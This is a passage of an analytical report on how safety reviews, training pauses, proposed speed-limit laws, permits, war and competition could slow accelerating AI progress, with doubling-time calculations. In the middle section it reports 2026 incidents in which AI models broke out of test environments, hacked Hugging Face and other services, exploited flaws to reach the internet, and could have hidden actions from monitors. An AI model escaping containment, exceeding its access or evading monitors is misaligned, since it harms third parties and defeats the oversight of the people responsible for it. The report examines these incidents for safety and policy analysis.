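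In the same month, the AI Futures Project published a new model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because it predicts that AI will speed up research less before then. In the new model, after coding, AI automates "research taste", the ability to choose the right experiments. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) explains that superhuman taste then drives further acceleration.

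Davidson and Houlden instead convert every improvement in AI into an equivalent number of extra researchers. The difference is important because, with a fixed supply of chips, extra researchers soon run short of compute for experiments, whereas better research taste gets more out of each experiment. The speed of the explosion in the AI Futures model therefore depends heavily on how much taste improves with each doubling of effective compute. Nobody has measured this for AI that is better at research than people.

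With the parameters that one of its creators prefers, the model gives a 38 per cent chance that improvements in taste alone would keep progress accelerating. Its median run takes five years to get from automated coding to superintelligence. He expects this to take two years, because he thinks the model leaves out things that would speed up progress.

METR's main criticism is about the forecast date of automation. Changing one assumption, that the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, moves the forecast for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's own simpler model doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it doesn't forecast how fast progress would be after full automation.

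## How regulation, caution and conflict could slow progress

Nearly every forecast of accelerating progress assumes that nobody steps in to slow it. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50 per cent if AI improves only software, 75 per cent if it also designs better chips, and 90 per cent if AI and robots build the chips as well. Their figures leave out human bottlenecks such as regulation and conflict, so they say the true chances are lower, but they don't estimate by how much.

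The effect of a human bottleneck depends on whether it recurs. A single six-month ban would delay later progress by six months, but progress could still reach the same top speed. A delay that recurs with every gain in capability lowers the top speed, however good the technology is. A legal limit on how capable AI may become would end the growth early, much as a physical limit would.

### A review after every tenfold gain

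Suppose a lab must stop all other work for a two-week safety review each time its effective training compute grows tenfold. At the recent pace of tenfold a year, the review adds 14 days to 365, or about 4 per cent. If effective compute doubled every day, a tenfold gain would take only 3.3 days, and the review would stretch that to 17.3 days. Effective compute would then double about once every five days, which is 21 times the recent pace instead of 110 times.

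One doubling is about 0.3 of a tenfold gain, so

doubling time with reviews = doubling time without reviews + 0.3 × length of review

With a two-week review, the second term is 4.2 days, so even a lab that could do its research instantly would need 4.2 days for each doubling.

| Doubling time without reviews | With a two-week review | With a 90-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 110 days | 114 days | 137 days |
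| 30 days | 34 days | 57 days |
| 7 days | 11 days | 34 days |
| 1 day | 5 days | 28 days |

Less frequent reviews would slow progress less. If the lab stopped only after each thousandfold gain, it could double its effective compute every 2.4 days. Continuing other work during reviews would also help. A lab that kept going at half speed during reviews would reach the next tenfold gain before the previous review ended, so it would always be under review and would double its effective compute every two days.

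AI could also do the reviewing. If it cut each review from two weeks to half a day, a lab that could otherwise double its effective training compute every day would double it every 1.15 days. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will soon do most of the company's security work and that this will let its safeguards keep up with its models.

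OpenAI still relies on people to respond to likely security breaches. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast as a person could do 15 hours' worth of human thinking in that time.

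The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored models use. With a fixed stock of chips, that would reduce the monitored work by about a sixth. This overhead grows in proportion to the work, so, unlike a fixed review period, it doesn't create a minimum doubling time.

### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI model hosting company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI responded by no longer running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a restricted way to run code and then decided case by case what else could resume.

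OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

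The next pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

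In a separate review, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

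The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about 7 per cent of a year. OpenAI lost less than 25 days of progress because much of its work continued. At one doubling a day, 25 days of progress would amount to 7.5 orders of magnitude, more than half of the 12 that Forethought estimates remain from software improvements.

Both pauses followed an incident, so they don't show that OpenAI would stop at regular intervals during an explosion. But if incidents result from growing capability rather than the passing of time, faster progress would make them more frequent. A lab that had to stop for 11 days after each tenfold gain in effective compute could double it only every 4.3 days on average, even if it could otherwise do so daily.

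Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safety and security. It said no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reported the delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, and it was still in effect in early December. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

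Smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) argued that such steps could slow Anthropic beyond the six-week pause, though their effect would shrink as AI took over the research.

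At the recent pace, effective training compute doubles about 0.4 times in six weeks. At one doubling a day, it would double 42 times, a gain of 12.6 orders of magnitude, which is slightly more than Forethought's whole estimate for software. A lab that expected to gain that much in six weeks would be less willing to agree to a delay of that length.

### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for slower progress in September. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, he said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. Second, the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage.

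METR's findings in November partly support the first reason. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. That is close to the sustained twofold acceleration that Anthropic judged in July was not happening.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where coordination might otherwise be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with evaluators.

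He argued that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well, though he was not proposing to halt training. The 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense to him because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the idea into five principles for a law: risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a general rule for pacing capabilities. Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next frontier models. The lab could still use the model for safety work during that time, and an expert agency could extend the wait. Anthropic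 will begin with a voluntary wait of 14 days.

A waiting period slows a lab less than the review in the earlier example, because the lab can keep using its older models. The lab loses only the extra speed that the new model would have given it. Suppose each new model doubles the pace of research, and producing one takes 90 days of work at today's pace. The table shows how long it would take to produce five models in a row.

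| Waiting period for each new model | Days to produce five models |
|---|---|
| None | 174 |
| 14 days | 201 |
| 60 days | 262 |
| 90 days | 292 |

In this example, Anthropic's wait adds about four weeks, and the longest wait proposed for the law adds about four months. Even the 90-day wait mainly gives people longer to notice that progress is accelerating. It doesn't limit how fast progress can get, because each model still makes research faster once the wait is over.

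The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the voluntary version is hardly worth having. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the dangerous level of capability. Six 14-day waits would then add at most 12 weeks, even if all research stopped during each one. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic ought to stop the car but has offered only to slow from 90 km/h to 85.

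A law would also have to specify how much improvement starts a new waiting period. Anthropic's commitment applies to each new model that advances the frontier. A lab that updated its model every few hours, as Cursor does, might never release a version that was clearly a new generation, though the gains would add up. If every update counted, the lab could use only versions at least two weeks old for capabilities research.

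Amodei's final principle could slow progress more. Under it, a regulator would block the training or use of models whose capabilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safety. He prefers this to a limit on computing power but does not say where the thresholds should be, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

OpenAI proposed something similar on the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they suggest defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They also want limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Society could raise these limits as it grew more confident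 in the safeguards.

Under either proposal, capabilities could not outpace safety research for long. If AI sped up both equally, the thresholds might cause little delay. But OpenAI says that models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, and it wants the first threshold to depend on how well developers can monitor them. If developers took a year to solve that problem, they could not pass the threshold for at least a year, however short the doubling time had been.

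### What laws require now

Existing laws mostly make developers assess risks and disclose information. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but they don't need permission to start training. The European Commission can order a model off the EU market, but that would not in itself stop an American company from using the model in its own research, the use that matters for a software explosion.

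New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. If effective training compute doubled every day, a model three doublings more advanced could exist by the time the report arrived. Staff can write these reports while research continues, so this kind of law slows progress mainly by exposing problems that lead someone to intervene.

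A law that slowed development would have to give someone the power to stop it. Anthropic has proposed that a US government agency should be able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, much as the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also meet a size threshold. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that the agency should also be able to block training runs and a company's internal use of its models.

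The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would easily cover today's largest training runs, since Grok 4 took about 50 times as much, but it might not cover the short runs that very fast progress requires. A cluster that could repeat Grok 4's training in three months would do only about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a day. If the law counted each run separately, a lab making one-day runs could stay below the threshold while its models became far more capable. A threshold based on capability, which Amodei now prefers, avoids this problem, but capability is much harder to measure than compute.

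### Permits for factories and data centres

Governments and local residents have many more chances to delay growth in chips and power than to delay software progress, because chips and power depend on physical construction. A software lab can have all its chips in a few places, but an expanding industry needs land, power lines, mines and factories, and each may need its own permit.

Binder's formula for construction delays also applies to permit delays if a project's money and equipment sit idle until approval. If industry could double every year without delays, a one-year permit wait for every new plant would lengthen the doubling time to 19 months. If industry could double every month, the same wait would lengthen the doubling time to about five months.

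Builders could avoid much of this by applying early for plants they expected to have the money to build later. A year-long wait would then cause little delay, as long as officials could process a growing number of applications. A fixed limit on approvals per year would slow growth more, because output could grow only by the same amount each year instead of compounding.

Binder still expects rapid physical growth, and in an interview with Forethought he defended his estimate of roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. That is plausible for a country whose rules add months to each project, but a country that refused permission for most projects would grow more slowly, however good its robots were.

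Such refusals would have little immediate effect on a software explosion. They would matter more if software alone could not keep progress accelerating and the lab needed new chips.

### War, chip supplies and sabotage

Advanced chips depend on a supply chain that runs through several countries. Davidson and colleagues think an intelligence explosion that relies on better chip technology would probably involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. Taiwan is the most exposed, because TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI chips and has most of its advanced factories there. An invasion or blockade could stop deliveries, and replacement factories would take years to build.

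The chips already in data centres would keep working. If the world's AI computing power would otherwise have tripled again, as in 2025, a one-year interruption in chip supply would leave it at a third of its expected level. Software improvements alone, at their recent pace, would raise effective training compute about 3.2-fold that year, instead of tenfold. Research might also slow, because some software gains appear only as training runs get larger.

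A war over Taiwan would therefore leave the world with a fixed stock of chips, as Davidson and Houlden assume in their forecasts. Losing Taiwan's factories wouldn't prevent an explosion if software improvements alone could sustain one, but otherwise it might delay one for years.

Attacks on data centres would directly slow software progress. Destroying half of a lab's chips would remove one doubling of its effective compute, or about three and a half months of progress at the recent pace. At one doubling a day, software improvements could make up for that in a day if research continued at full speed, but research would slow because the lab would have only half as many chips to run its experiments and AI researchers. To hold a fast-moving lab back for long, attackers would have to destroy nearly all its chips or keep attacking.

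The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 to slow China's AI progress. Amodei wants to keep those export controls and also limit China's remote use of data centres elsewhere. The controls slow American labs only by reducing the sales that fund new chips. They may also make restraint easier, since a lab with a longer lead can pause for longer before a rival catches up. But they give China a reason to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on other countries.

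Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more aggressive kind of restraint in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominating the world through AI. A state could secretly corrupt the rival's training runs and, if that failed, bomb its data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

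The analogy with nuclear deterrence is weak when AI progress is very fast. A nuclear attack is obvious, but satellites may not be able to detect an algorithmic breakthrough inside a company. If a rival took a month to detect an intelligence explosion and decide how to respond, a lab doubling its effective compute daily would have doubled it 30 times. States that feared reacting too late might attack on weak evidence and start a war over a project that was never close to achieving dominance. A lab could also protect its data centres by hiding, burying or dispersing them. Sabotage could more plausibly slow a large, visible construction programme than stop a few weeks of software progress.

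### Whether restraint can survive competition

In February 2026, before any of the year's training pauses, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to stop training if its models became more capable than it could control. According to Axios, its reasoning concerned what would happen if one developer paused to add safety measures and others did not. OpenAI made a related complaint in November. It said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and it couldn't know whether its rivals were following comparable standards.

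Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He hopes to gain an extra year or two, which is longer than the American lead over China. The United States could therefore slow down that much without China's cooperation only if it were willing to lose the lead or if export controls slowed China enough. Securing that cooperation is the last and hardest of Amodei's three steps.

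If progress were very fast, each day of delay would matter more. A lab two weeks behind at the recent pace has about 8 per cent less effective compute than the leader. If both labs were doubling their effective compute daily, it would have about 1/16,000 as much. At either pace, the leader could pause for two weeks before the other lab caught up, but with daily doubling it would give up a much larger advantage. The lagging lab would have an equally strong reason not to stop.

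*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper, describes ways for companies to stop together when a model fails safety tests. The weakest is voluntary and relies on public pressure. Stronger ones use an agreement between companies or a shared auditor whose findings would make all of them pause, and the strongest would legally require testing and pausing. The pauses of 2026 were voluntary, and each company stopped alone. Amodei now argues that only a law can ensure widespread compliance, since one company that ignores the rules could endanger everyone.

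Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks a domestic law would be inadequate because it would not bind China. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he estimates that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

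Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes careful companies can build it safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Amodei says a company at the front can encourage others to adopt better safety practices, but admits that its lead also speeds up the field. thezvi thinks the benefit doesn't justify the faster progress, because the safety standards it encourages are still far too low.

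They disagree mainly about how long it takes to make AI safe. A modest lead and a few agreements might provide enough time if it takes a year or two, but no one's current lead would be enough if it takes ten.

Fear of losing a war can also make progress faster than in peacetime. The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942 because it feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb first, and it tested one three years later. A government in a similar position could buy more chips, waive permits and overrule safety reviews. The extra money would help only if the war left the chip supply intact.

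Binder argued in the Forethought interview that, over a longer period, competition makes a decision to keep physical growth low unstable. Industry that doubled every year would be 32 times its original size after five years, while industry growing 3 per cent a year would be 16 per cent larger. Few governments would accept that gap with a rival, and if one did, its choice could make no difference because other countries could keep building chips.

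The countries with the best AI may not be the ones that expand their industry fastest. Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to start in the United States, but think an explosion in chip production could depend more on China and the Gulf states, which have strong industry and more permissive rules. In a podcast for Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to human-level AI and still achieve industrial dominance. An American law that paused software research might therefore limit a software explosion but have little effect on an explosion in chip production.
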